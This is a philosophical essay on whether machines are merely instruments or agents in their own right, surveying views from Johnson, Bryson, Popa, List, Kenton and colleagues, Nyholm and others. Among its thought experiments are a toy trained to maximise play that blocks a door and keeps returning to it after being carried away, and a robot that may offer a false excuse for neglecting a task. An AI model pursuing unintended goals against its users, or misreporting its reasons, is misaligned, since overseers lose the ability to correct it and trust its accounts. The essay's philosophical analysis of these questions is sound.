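The philosophers Deborah Johnson and Elena Popa and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson give reasons to think that machines have no ends of their own, or at least that their ends come from people.

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, starts from the usual philosophical account of action, which has five conditions:

1. There is an agent with beliefs, desires and an intention to act.
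2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The inner state causes the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect on the world.
5. The effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks computers plausibly meet the last four conditions. When MCAS pushed down the nose of a 737 MAX, for example, the tail surface moved, a state of the program caused the movement, the aircraft dived, and the people aboard were harmed. But she argues that computers cannot meet the first condition, because they have no mental states. Even if someone described them as having beliefs, she argues, they would still have no intentions to act, because these arise from an agent's freedom.

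Johnson distinguishes computers from rocks. Both behave as they must, but people create and deploy computers on purpose. A computer therefore has what she calls intentionality, a directedness that comes from its designer and that its user draws on. Boeing, for example, gave MCAS the purpose of keeping the aircraft's nose from rising too far. Johnson thinks that when someone acts with a machine, the designer, machine and user all contribute to the action, and that moral evaluation should cover all three. For this reason, she calls the machine a "moral entity", though not a moral agent.

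Johnson's argument depends heavily on what "freedom" means. She says that she is using the traditional conception of moral agency, and she leaves her opponents the option of attacking it. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders did so by describing agents without mentioning mental states. Johnson replies that their description leaves out the people who design and use the machine. She argues that future computers will be products of human decisions, however independently they behave. This is close to Ada Lovelace's claim that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could originate nothing.

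Bryson (2010) argues in *Robots Should Be Slaves* that people own robots outright and determine their goals, either directly or indirectly by specifying a robot's intelligence or how it acquires that intelligence. She thinks that treating robots as persons dehumanises real people and leads to bad decisions about resources and responsibility. In a radio discussion, Philosophy Talk's *Could Robots Be Persons?*, she also said that an unpredictable robot cannot be a safe product, and warned of moral hazard if designers were not liable for what their robots do.

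Bryson (2015), in *clones should not be slaves*, explains what she meant by the title of her chapter, which has caused understandable offence. She agrees that nobody should own a moral subject, a being whose interests count for their own sake. But she argues that people will own whatever they manufacture, so they should not manufacture moral subjects, and should build robots without the traits that would make them moral subjects.

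Bryson's argument is partly advice to engineers not to build moral subjects, and that advice would be pointless if no machine could ever be one. The argument therefore gives a reason to keep machines as instruments, but it does not show that every possible machine would be only an instrument.

Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, concedes that some AI systems are more complex than simple tools and have a minimal kind of agency, because they do things by themselves in pursuit of a goal. But in her view, that goal belongs to the people who designed and approved the system. A machine may set itself sub-goals, but these exist only to serve the higher goal.

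Her main example is software that monitors a patient's mental health and learns to recognise warning signs. Suppose it gets an ambiguous message and overestimates the risk of self-harm. Someone who studied only its calculations could explain how it reached that estimate, but to see why erring in this direction makes sense, they would have to know that the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help.

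Popa contrasts this with animals, whose goals of survival and reproduction have a biological explanation. Even if scientists made artificial organisms that could reproduce, she argues, the offspring would exist because reproduction suited the research project. This is a good explanation of why such organisms would exist, but it is less clear that it settles what they would pursue once alive. For example, farmers breed sheep for wool, but a sheep that runs from a dog is trying to escape danger.

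Defenders of the instrument view also disagree about whether it must stay true. Johnson says that computers do not meet the condition and *cannot*. Margaryan (2025) makes a weaker claim in *AI is not an agent*, a reply to the historian Yuval Harari, who said that AI is an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. She says an agent must act with forethought and intention, and must regulate and reflect on its own actions, which machines *currently* cannot do. On her view, a new machine might not be an instrument, so the claim needs rechecking as machines change.

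### A machine that chooses its own means

A carpenter's arm controls where the axe falls, whereas a self-driving car determines its own route. An article in Catholic Insight (2026) draws the same contrast for writing. If a poem appears in a Word document, the person at the keyboard wrote it. When ChatGPT answers a question, no person chooses the words. People designed the underlying model, but it produces each answer on its own.

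This is a particular problem for Aquinas's account, because he identified the principal cause partly by what the effect resembles. A chatbot's poem resembles anyone's design much less than the couch resembled the craftsman's. If a user asks for a sad poem about a lighthouse, the poem matches the request in subject and mood, but its individual lines match nothing the user had in mind, and the programmers never thought about the poem at all.

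Defenders can reply that choosing the means is different from choosing the end. When a passenger asks for the airport, the car may choose to take the ring road and slow down at a certain junction. These are sub-goals in Popa's sense, which can be checked by changing the destination. If the passenger asks for the railway station instead, the car should drop the ring road unless it also leads there. If the car took the ring road whatever the destination, that behavior would need some other explanation.

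This works well for the airport but less well when the passenger says "take me somewhere nice". The passenger has not chosen a place, so if the car picks a beach, it is not just finding a way to get where the passenger decided to go. A defender would have to say that the car's makers supplied the rest of the goal by building or training the car to treat certain places as nice, and that they must supply more of it when the request is vaguer.

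A taxi driver gets his destination from the passenger and chooses only the route, yet everyone agrees that he is driving. Taking an end from someone else evidently doesn't make him a tool. He remains an agent because he has other ends, such as earning a living and getting home for dinner, and could refuse the fare because of them. So defenders of the view that machines are only instruments need to show both that the passenger supplied the self-driving car's destination and that the car has no other ends.

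In *An Agent or a Tool?*, Holtgrave (2025) tries to avoid this difficulty. He grants that AI can be described as an agent and asks whether that is ever the better description when a person is also involved. He imagines a painter who buys a robot that paints to order. It draws a single line perfectly, but when she asks for anything complicated, it often produces something she did not intend. In time she learns how to instruct it and what to expect. A visitor to the gallery says the robot made the picture. The painter says she made it, in the same sense that she makes pictures with a brush.

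According to Holtgrave, the visitor sees a second agent only because he does not know how to use the robot. If someone burns their hair trying to dry it with a toaster, the toaster's agency is a bad explanation. Holtgrave does not require users to understand a tool completely, since a photographer can master a camera without knowing the physics inside it. He also thinks it does not matter that AI programs often give different outputs for the same input, because a person can throw dice and intend whatever comes up, and Dadaist artists deliberately used chance to make their work.

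Holtgrave is surely right that surprise is poor evidence of agency. But skill in directing something is also poor evidence that it is a tool. A conductor who has worked with an orchestra for twenty years knows precisely what each gesture will produce, yet the violinists are not tools. Holtgrave would agree, because he thinks that two people who make something together are agents in the same full sense. His argument applies only to cases where one party is an agent in some weaker sense. He assumes at the start that robots belong in this weaker class, so the painter's skill cannot show that they do.

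### A speed limiter that the driver cannot switch off

If the makers supply part of the end, they may supply a part that the user does not want. Suppose a maker builds a car that cannot go faster than 70 miles per hour, and the driver has no way of turning the limiter off. If she uses the pedal to ask for a speed u, the car's speed v is

v = min(u, 70)

Below 70, the car does exactly what she asks. Above 70, pressing harder makes no difference, although every part is working.

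Now suppose she does not know about the limiter and pulls out to overtake a lorry travelling at 60 miles per hour. She needs to gain 80 metres on it and expects to do so at 80 miles per hour, which would take about 9 seconds and 320 metres of road. The limiter holds her to 70, so it takes about 18 seconds and 560 metres. She is on the wrong side of the road for twice as long as she planned, with a car coming towards her.

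It is hard to say whose instrument her car is at that moment. She is steering it and wants to pass the lorry, but its speed now depends on the maker's setting. The car would be going faster if the maker had chosen 80, and she can't speed it up with the pedal. The maker presumably chose 70 to prevent accidents, so neither person wanted what is about to happen.

Johnson can reply that the car is carrying out part of the driver's purpose and part of the maker's, since she already holds that designers and users both contribute to what people do with machines. A conflict between two people over a tool does not make the tool a third agent, just as a sledge does not become an agent when two children pull it in different directions.

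That seems right about the car, but it means giving up the simplest form of the instrument view, in which the *user* acts and the machine is her means of acting. The driver used the car to pass the lorry, but she did not choose to pass it at 70, even though her foot was on the pedal. Instrumental agency, in which the machine only carries out the user's purpose, describes the steering here but not the speed.

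Looking inside the car would not show whose purpose the limiter serves, because the electronics could be identical whether the maker fitted it to reduce accidents, a haulage company ordered it to save fuel, or the driver asked for it herself last year after a speeding fine. In the last case, the car would be her instrument even while it resisted her foot, because she would be using it to carry out her earlier decision.

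Johnson and Powers (2006), in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, ask how far a person acting for a client may go to achieve what the client wants, and what limits might apply to a computer acting for a user. A solicitor who refuses to forge a document still works for her client. Similarly, the limiter might restrict how the car serves its driver without making the car serve somebody else. But a client normally knows that solicitors do not forge documents and can plan accordingly, whereas the driver who pulled out behind the lorry could not plan for the limiter.

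Some settings are harder to notice than a speed limiter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of search engines, which affect what people see by how they order results. The driver finds out about the limiter when she reaches 70, but someone who clicks on the first result may never learn that the ranking influenced her choice. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek calls such technologies "active mediators" because they help to shape what people perceive and do. Defenders of the instrument view can accept this, as Johnson more or less does, if they don't take "instrument" to mean "neutral".

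Adding the maker makes it harder to apply Davison's definition, on which an instrument acts only because an agent moves it. The maker of the limiter isn't moving anything while the driver overtakes. He chose the setting years ago and may have died since. If we treat the setting as a standing order, like a king's command that his servants carry out while he sleeps, then every designed feature of every machine is also an order, and it becomes hard to see what a machine would have to do to not be an instrument.

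### Where the ends have to come from

The instrument view works best for machines whose designers wrote their rules. At Warsaw, the A320's software kept the thrust reversers shut while the crew were trying to stop, and the useful response was to find out why the designers had chosen the rule that caused this and to change it. Attributing purposes to the software would have added nothing. The view also explains why a machine can become much more powerful without becoming more of an agent. A crane lifts more than a pulley, but the purpose of moving the load still belongs to the person using it.

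The view that machines are only instruments fits less well when a radio-controlled toy picks up a neighbour's transmitter. The child next door is moving the toy without knowing it exists, so she is not using it, and for a few minutes it serves nobody's purpose. A defender can treat this like the axe that slips, since the toy only goes where the stray signals send it and shows no sign of pursuing anything.

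When a machine can learn, it is harder to tell whether it has made a mistake or is pursuing a goal of its own. Popa discusses a robot toy, designed to entertain a child, that learns to run around the flat and injures the child in a collision. She argues that running around was part of entertaining the child, and that the toy violated a second requirement, safety, which its designers should have built in. This is persuasive because the running still served the purpose its designers had chosen.

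Suppose instead that the designers train the toy to maximise hours of play, and it learns to block the bedroom door so that the child cannot leave. Blocking the door is still a sub-goal, though an unwelcome one. Now suppose the family gives the child's room to a lodger, and the toy keeps blocking the door, going around furniture to get there and returning whenever someone carries it away. Blocking the door no longer produces any play, so by the check that worked for the ring road, it is no longer a sub-goal of anything the designers asked for.

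Defenders could say that the designers gave the toy this end by accident. Bryson's claim that people determine robots' goals "directly or indirectly" allows for this. But giving a machine an end can mean wanting it to pursue that end or merely causing it to. If causing is enough, the claim is true of every machine people will ever build, whatever it does, and no observation could count against it. If the designers must have wanted the end, the claim can be tested, and it is true of the axe and the speed limiter but false of the toy at the lodger's door.

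## The view that machines are agents because of how they function

The toy that keeps blocking the lodger's door goes around furniture to get there and comes back whenever someone carries it away. On the functional view, behavior like this makes something an agent. *Functional agency* is agency that people ascribe to a system because of what it does. Someone who holds this view can agree that the designers trained the goal into the toy and still say that the toy is now pursuing it.

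The hard part is saying which behaviour counts as agency. A river also flows around obstacles and returns to its old bed when someone removes a dam, so a test for agency has to be strict enough to exclude rivers, but not so strict that it excludes dogs as well as machines. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests, and some very simple devices pass some of them and fail others.

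### Choosing what to observe

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) gives three criteria for agency. A system is interactive if it changes state in response to a stimulus, autonomous if it can change state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which it changes state. A wound-up music box is autonomous in this sense, but it fails the other two criteria because it hardly responds to anything and never changes the rules by which it plays.

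Whether a system meets the criteria depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features that an observer has chosen to look at. Take a heating controller that learns when a family gets up. It stores a start time s, and every day it moves s a tenth of the way towards the time w at which its motion sensor first notices somebody:

new s = s + 0.1(w − s)

The family has been getting up at six. Then the school holidays begin and everyone sleeps until eight. After seven days s is 8 − 2 × 0.9⁷, or about 7.04, so the heating comes on at roughly three minutes past seven.

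Someone who observes only the room, the dial and the radiators would say that the controller meets all three criteria. It responds to the dial, it comes on in the morning without anyone touching it, and its rule has changed from "start at six" to "start at seven". An engineer who can also see s and the formula would say that s is part of the controller's state and that the rule is the formula, which did not change during the week. At her level of abstraction, the controller is not adaptable, so it is not an agent.

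Neither of them is mistaken, and Floridi and Sanders accept that agency depends on the level of abstraction. An awkward consequence is that any program that learns by a fixed rule, however much it learns, will fail the adaptability test for an observer who can see the rule, as its designer usually can. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same method to show differences between human moral agents and computers. It also criticizes Floridi and Sanders for not exploring whether a program that changes itself could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for it. The family's description of the heating controller is a poor reason to excuse the engineer who wrote the formula.

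Floridi and Sanders do not claim that it would excuse her, because they separate agency from responsibility. On their account, an agent is good if all its actions respect some threshold on the observed features, and evil if any action violates it. A controller that let a baby's bedroom fall below a threshold of 16 degrees would be doing evil in this limited sense, even though it had no mental states and deserved no blame. They accept that this greatly enlarges the class of moral agents, which can now include animals, organisations and software.

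### Explaining a machine by its goals

Most people who play chess against a computer predict its moves by thinking about what it wants and knows. They expect it to take a bishop because it wants the piece and can see that nothing defends it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the *intentional stance*. He contrasted it with a physical stance, which would involve predicting the next move by working out what the circuits will do. He defined an "intentional system" as anything about which people can make many good predictions from the intentional stance.

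List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, uses the intentional stance to identify agents but not to define agency. If an agent is whatever people can usefully treat as one, agency seems to depend on the observer. List thinks agency is a real capacity, and that the success of the intentional stance is evidence for it. He compares this to a driving licence, which indicates that its holder can drive but is not the ability itself. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, but they think it exists whether or not anyone uses it to explain anything. On List's reading, people can therefore be wrong about whether a machine is an agent even when treating it as one has let them predict its behaviour quite successfully.

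He proposes three conditions:

- *Intentional agency*: the system acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: there are different courses of action that it could take.
- *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

A belief here is a representation of how things are, and a desire is a representation of how they should become, or a ranking of possible outcomes. List says that a system meeting all three conditions has free will in a fairly modest sense, which is what a judge looks for when distinguishing a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker. Free will in this sense does not require consciousness, and it is not enough for moral responsibility, which in his view also requires a capacity for moral thought. He finds it plausible that great apes have it.

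### Why the robot turned left

Causal control is the condition that bears most directly on where a machine's movements come from. According to List, a person's mental state is a *difference-making cause* of an action if two counterfactuals are true:

1. Without that state, the person would not act in this way.
2. In similar circumstances, the same state would again lead to the same action.

He thinks that machine states that play the role of beliefs and goals can meet the same test. Suppose a delivery robot with a parcel for 12 Mill Lane comes to a junction and turns left. Its memory holds the address as its goal, along with a map that shows Mill Lane on the left.

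To check the first counterfactual, an engineer gives the robot a parcel for an address on the right and leaves everything else the same. If the robot now turns right, the first counterfactual holds, because the robot does not turn left without the goal of reaching Mill Lane. To check the second, she gives it the Mill Lane parcel again and changes things that should not matter, such as the weather, the battery level and the number of pedestrians. If it still turns left every time, the second counterfactual holds too, and the goal is a difference-making cause of the turn. A robot whose bent axle pulled it left would fail the first check, because it would go left with either parcel.

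A rival explanation is that the exact pattern of voltages in the robot's chips caused the turn. The pattern passes the second check, since the same voltages in similar surroundings would produce the same turn. But it fails the first because, although the voltages carried out the turn, the turn did not depend on their exact values. If a single digit in the robot's record of motor temperatures had been different, the pattern would have been different too, but the robot would still have turned left.

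List makes the same argument about people. His intention to vote "yes" in a committee meeting is a better explanation of why he raises his arm than any particular state of his neurons. He also describes states such as intentions as control variables, meaning things one can change to alter the outcome systematically. To make the robot go right, one should change the address rather than the voltages.

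The phrase "similar circumstances" leaves some room for argument. If roadworks close the left turn, the robot will keep its goal and turn right. List can say that the circumstances are no longer similar when the road is closed, which seems fair. But an engineer would have to decide which circumstances are similar before running the test, because otherwise she could excuse any failure afterwards.

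A bigger problem is that the robot's goal is not the only difference-making cause of its turn. A clerk at the depot typed in the address, and her choice is one too. If she had typed a different address, the robot would have turned right, and whenever she types Mill Lane, it turns left. Likewise, when a mother sends her son out for milk, both her request and his intention make a difference to whether he goes.

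So the two counterfactuals can distinguish the delivery robot from one that the clerk steers with a joystick, where no goal inside the robot affects what it does. But they do not show that the delivery robot's goal is its own rather than the clerk's. Philosophers raise a similar worry about people in manipulation arguments, which use cases where somebody has implanted a person's goals.

### Whether a fixed program leaves anything to choose

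The robot's program is deterministic. Given the complete state of its memory and sensors, only one next step can follow, so it seems the robot never had a choice at the junction.

Many philosophers would say that this does not matter. In a survey that List cites, almost 60% of respondents were compatibilists, who hold that free will and determinism can both be real. But some compatibilists drop the requirement that a free agent could have done otherwise. Dennett did so in some of his writings, citing Martin Luther, who allegedly said that he could do no other and still seems to have acted freely. List keeps the requirement and thinks Luther could have recanted, though only by abandoning his values.

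List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which one describes the system. Suppose two routes back to the depot are equally short, and the robot's program breaks ties using the last digit of its clock, sending it left if the digit is even and right if it is odd. Someone who knows only the robot's goal, map and position will say that it could go either way, while someone who also knows the clock reading will say that it can go only one way. The first description leaves out detail but is not false. A system can therefore be deterministic in its circuits and indeterministic at the level of goals and beliefs, which List thinks is the level that matters for choice.

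A tossed coin has the same property. Described as "a coin in the air", it could land either way, even if its exact speed and spin settle the result. List answers that this openness counts only if the best explanation of the system treats it as choosing, and attributing wants to a coin doesn't explain its behavior better. The condition about alternative possibilities therefore depends heavily on the one about intentional agency, as List more or less says. Anyone who explains that the robot turned left because that way was shorter has already assumed that it could have taken the longer way.

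A sceptic can object that this is only a fact about how people explain robots. List has to answer that if an explanation is indispensable, that is evidence about the thing it explains. His case therefore depends on whether people do need to explain robots this way.

He does not need the robot to be unpredictable. His friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant because they know he dislikes alcohol, but he still chooses his drink.

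List offers these conditions as criteria and does not try to settle whether any present AI system meets them. He reports that *Artificial intelligence and free will* (Martela, 2025) uses the same conditions to argue that some agents built on language models have "functional free will". List finds this broadly consistent with his own approach but would drop the word "functional", because it suggests a lesser version of some physical free will, and he thinks free will exists only at the level of agents.

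Martela's claim depends partly on whether language models have stable internal states that work like beliefs. Critics point out that a model may contradict itself when a user rephrases a question, and call such models "stochastic parrots" that only produce statistically likely text. Levinstein and Herrmann, whom List quotes, reply that accurate beliefs might help a model predict text even if nobody trained it to have any, so the question is largely empirical. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) found that models they examined had internal representations of places and dates that stayed stable when the prompts changed. This is fairly good evidence for something like the delivery robot's map, but not yet for anything like the address.

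### The mouse on the ice

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a different test. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they choose actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be no different if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

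Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy. With probability 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by going right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is there:

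0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30, so it should choose right.

Now an experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right with probability only 0.1. The two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left. Or she puts the cheese back and makes the ice much worse, so that the mouse ends up where it meant to go only a quarter of the time. Choosing right then gives

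0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

and the mouse does better by aiming left in the expectation of slipping right. A clockwork mouse that always ran to the right would do as well as the real one in the original set-up, but it would not make either switch.

The same kind of experiment can distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese. She can also prevent its choice from affecting where it goes, for example by carrying it. If it then stops responding to where the cheese is likely to be, it made its earlier switches for the sake of their results.

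Kenton and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that takes experimental results and marks which variables are decisions and which are goals. It needs a lot of input. The mouse example has three variables (the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese), and each has a mechanism behind it (how the mouse decides, how slippery the ice is and where the cheese tends to be). These six items form thirty ordered pairs. For each pair, the algorithm needs data on whether changing the first item affects the second while the experimenter holds the other four fixed at whatever values he or she chooses.

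The mouse must also have a chance to learn about the changes, which in practice takes many repeated trials, and infinitely many for complete precision. The proof that the algorithm is correct assumes, among other things, that agents always choose the best available policy and break ties in the same way. Real mice and most programs do not behave this way. Under weaker assumptions, the algorithm can still find decisions, but it may also report some that are not there.

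Somebody also has to choose the variables. If the experimenter leaves the cheese out of her model, the algorithm will label the mouse's position as its goal. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the frame used to model the system. The heating controller raised the same difficulty, but here the verdict at least depends on a list of variables, which two people can write down and compare.

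The toy at the lodger's door is harder to classify under this definition than it looks, because it may be following the same rule as before when it steers around a sofa that its sensors detect. One could test whether it adapts its rule by swapping the wires to its wheels, so that a signal to go left makes it go right. The toy counts as an agent if it learns to reach the door again, but not if it keeps driving into the wall.

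Many machines would not count as agents on this view. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error with rewards, and engineers then usually stop the learning and use the finished policy. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, because it would have produced a different policy if the world had been different, but they generally do not count the finished policy.

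List's test can give the opposite answer to the definition in *Discovering Agents*. A delivery robot with a fixed program passes both of List's counterfactuals, because its turns depend on the address in its memory. But if someone swaps the wires to its wheels, it will go the wrong way at every junction and never correct itself, so by that definition it is not an agent. List's test checks whether the action changes when the goal changes, while *Discovering Agents* checks whether the policy changes when the action's effects change. Ordinary human agents pass both tests, which may be why nobody needed to distinguish them before.

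### Thermostats

An old objection to the functional view is that it counts thermostats as agents. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room is too cold. One could say that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, believes it is at 18, and acts accordingly. If that is enough for agency, agents are everywhere, and we learn little about a machine by calling it one.

Kenton and colleagues argue that a thermostat is not an agent by itself, because if someone replaced the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on as the room got colder. But they count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the replacement. They consider it an important insight that simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. People who think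 machines are only instruments could say almost the same thing about the thermostat.

Others reply that agency comes in degrees. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, start from the definition in *Discovering Agents* and break it into three parts: generating actions towards an objective, representing how actions lead to outcomes, and adapting when that relation changes. They then place various systems on a scale for each part. These are four of their five examples:

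| System | Generating actions | Representing outcomes | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reacts to the temperature now | None | None |
| Self-driving car | Uses an estimate of its own state and its surroundings | Models what steering and braking will do | Adjusts its driving to conditions |
| Language model | Uses the conversation so far | Correlations between prompts and responses | Adjusts to the context, with its parameters unchanged |
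| Human | Uses flexible knowledge and beliefs | Imagines what would have happened otherwise | Reflects on experience and changes how they learn |

The thermostat ranks below the bottom of the scale because it has nothing in the last two columns. The entry for language models is the most open to dispute, since Gurnee and Tegmark's findings suggest that at least some models contain more than correlations between prompts and responses. Miehling and colleagues measure autonomy in how a system pursues an objective that somebody has specified, not autonomy in choosing objectives. A self-driving car could therefore score well even if all its objectives came from people, which is close to the minimal agency that Popa concedes.

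List agrees that agency can be richer or narrower, but he thinks people should treat a system as a choosing agent only if doing so explains it clearly better than not doing so. This rule excludes thermostats, because an engineer can explain a thermostat completely as a switch that responds to temperature, and talk of beliefs and desires adds nothing. There is often no workable way to explain human beings without such talk. List thinks the same is true of an AI system if it is too complex to explain in purely mechanical terms.

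His other example of a system that fails is a chess computer, which is less convincing. He says it can be described without mentioning choice, as a rule that takes each position on the board to exactly one next position. But there are far too many positions for anyone to write that rule out one by one. The practical way to state it is that the computer makes whichever move scores best by its objective function, which sounds very much like choosing. List concedes in a footnote that someone might argue this, and it looks like a good argument.

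The rule also seems to make agency depend on how clever the observers are. If a better engineer learned to follow every step of a very complex AI system, it would be odd for the system to stop being an agent as a result. List can reply that she would only have removed a piece of evidence, since he thinks a successful explanation indicates agency rather than creating it. He would then need another account of what agency consists in. One might look for it in how the system's parts are connected, as people who measure integrated information do.

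Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, avoids this problem by allowing both kinds of explanation. In his view, behaviour is an action if we can explain it as the result of a mechanism and can also reasonably explain it by reasons the agent gives. It can therefore still be an action when we know the mechanism completely. He imagines a household robot whose program he knows thoroughly. It has not done the dishes, and when he asks why, it answers that its joints are starting to rust and that its mechanic advised it to stay away from water until it has a protective coating. If he can routinely talk to the robot like this, Hooker thinks he can rationally regard it as an agent.

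Thermostats and mosquitoes fail this test because they have no reasons to give. But a machine that produces good sentences might give reasons that have nothing to do with what it did. List's counterfactuals can be used to check for this. Hooker could have the coating applied, tell the robot, and see whether it goes back to washing up. If it still leaves the dishes and gives a different excuse, the rust was probably never why it stopped.

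### Agents that take orders

Passing any of these tests may not show that a self-driving car is acting independently, or that the people around it are not. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) thinks that many writers on the ethics of robots have been too quick to infer independence from agency, and he distinguishes several kinds of agency to show where they went wrong.

The simplest kind of agency is pursuing a goal in a way that responds to the surroundings. Nyholm's example, from Philip Pettit, is a robot that moves around a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. A more advanced agent also follows rules while pursuing its goals, like a footballer who wants to score but will not pick up the ball. If someone with the authority to stop the agent or take over is supervising it, Nyholm calls this *supervised and deferential* agency. *Responsible*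 agency requires the ability to understand criticism of one's actions and to answer it or change course. Each kind of agency may be limited to a particular domain, such as driving.

Nyholm argues that the agency of self-driving cars and military robots is real but that people initiate, supervise and manage it. He therefore describes what happens on the road as a collaboration between people and machines in which some members have authority over others. He quotes a report in which the US military's Defense Science Board states that there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers or sailors.

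If Nyholm is right, a machine that carries out a user's goal has a kind of agency, called *instrumental agency*. This helps explain why a taxi driver is still driving even though the passenger chooses the destination. A self-driving car that takes the same passenger to the same airport can be driving too. Unlike the car, the taxi driver is also a responsible agent, because he can argue about the route, refuse the fare and defend himself if someone complains.

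The description also affects whom people hold responsible for a crash. Robert Sparrow argues that when an autonomous weapon kills someone, there may be nobody to blame, because its programmers and commanders could not fully predict or control it and there is no point in punishing a machine. Nyholm answers that unpredictability alone does not excuse anyone, since a person who knowingly uses a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm is responsible for what it does. Only a machine that was independent in some stronger sense could leave nobody responsible, and he thinks present machines mostly lack that independence.

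The companies in the two crashes he begins with seem to have agreed that people were responsible, but they named different people. When one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in February 2016, Google accepted some responsibility. When a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that May, killing the man in the car, Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible".

*The retribution-gap and responsibility-loci related to robots* raises the objection that several people may be involved with a machine without obviously collaborating. For example, the engineer who wrote a car's software and the passenger in the back seat may never have heard of each other. One can also accept that the car has supervised agency but doubt that it collaborates with anyone, because acting together may require abilities that taking orders does not. Responsibility for what the car does would then be like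 responsibility for what one does with any other instrument.

Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, go some way with Nyholm and then stop. They call a machine an agent if it has some control over a situation and works by rules that it may fail to meet. A hammer is not an agent by this standard, and nor is a wind-up toy, but an electric toy car with a program for steering in different circumstances is, in a very limited way. They distinguish four ways in which people and machines can interact:

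- *Coordination*: each has its own objective and takes account of the other, as when a virus scanner pauses because the user needs the computer's memory.
- *Collaboration*: they share a goal that the human set, and people have anticipated everything the machine may do.
- *Cooperation*: they share a goal that the human set, but people have not anticipated everything the machine may do.
- *Social partnership*: each can treat the other as an end in itself, and not merely as a means.

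Schmidt and Loidolt accept that machines can be partners in a weak sense when they collaborate or cooperate. They deny that machines can be social partners, because they think social partnership requires conscious experience on both sides. It is also not enough for a person to feel that the machine is a partner, because whether a machine is an end in itself depends on what it is.

To show how far cooperation could go without partnership, Schmidt and Loidolt imagine a rover exploring an unknown planet. It runs on solar power, yet it keeps taking winding routes through the shadow of a mountain. When the scientists on Earth try to steer it into the sun, it warns them that this route is worse, and they let it carry on. Months later, the scientists discover energy fields that nobody knew about, which would have drained the rover on the sunny route. The rover found something that its makers could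 not have told it to look for. Schmidt and Loidolt still call such machines tools that serve human purposes, because they see being an agent as compatible with being a tool.

They would also prefer people to speak of a machine's reliability and keep the word "trust" for partners. But they admit that there may be no criteria set in advance for deciding whether a machine like the rover is reliable. For several months the scientists could not have said whether the rover was working well or badly.

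People set the goals of the supervised car and the rover, and can step in. Nobody does this for the toy at the lodger's door, since neither the family nor the designers want the door blocked. If the toy is an agent at all, it is not a subordinate in a collaboration with anyone, and we cannot tell from Nyholm's account whose agency the lodger is dealing with.

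## The view that autonomy depends on how a system is organised inside

People who think that autonomy depends on internal organisation hold that two machines can behave in exactly the same way and still differ in causal autonomy, because the internal states of one do more to bring about its behaviour. The lodger could watch the toy at the door for years without seeing what happens between its sensors and its wheels, and on this view that is what determines the toy's autonomy.

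Two stairwell lights each stay on for three minutes after the last press of their button. The first contains a chain of three cells. A press puts a 1 in the first cell, every minute each cell passes its contents to the next, and the lamp is on while any cell holds a 1. The second contains a two-bit counter. A press sets it to 3, it counts down by one every minute, and the lamp is on until it reaches 0. If residents press both buttons at the same times, the two lamps will always go on and off together.

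Influence runs in only one direction in the chain, but it runs in a loop in the counter, where each digit helps determine what the other will be a minute later. On this view, differences of this kind, on a much larger scale, separate things that act for themselves from things that only pass on what happens to them, though nobody claims that the second light is much of an agent. List's condition of causal control also concerns inner states, but he would accept any wiring in which a system's goals and beliefs make the difference to what it does.

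### Systems that produce themselves

The biological version of this view goes back to the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who in the early 1970s described living things as *autopoietic*, or self-producing, machines. Protevi's *Autopoiesis outline* quotes the definition, in which such a machine "continuously generates and specifies its own organization" by producing its own components. A cell's chemicals, for example, make the membrane that holds them together. A car engine produces motion, but a factory makes its pistons, and somebody has to replace them when they wear out.

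Whether a system is autopoietic does not depend on its internal reliability. An engine could run reliably for fifty years without being autopoietic, while a cell that died within a day would have been autopoietic for as long as it lived. Nor does it depend on what the system is made of. In *On Machines, Living and Otherwise*, Maturana and Varela (1980) hold that the properties that matter in a system's components are the ways in which they interact.

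Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, argues that an autonomous agent needs an internal goal as well as *organisational closure*, which means that interactions among the parts produce the form of the whole without outside intervention. A whirlpool has closure, because the moving water maintains the pattern in which it moves, but it has no goal. A thermostat has a goal, its set temperature, but it did not build itself and does not maintain itself. Farnsworth has so far found both features together only in organisms.

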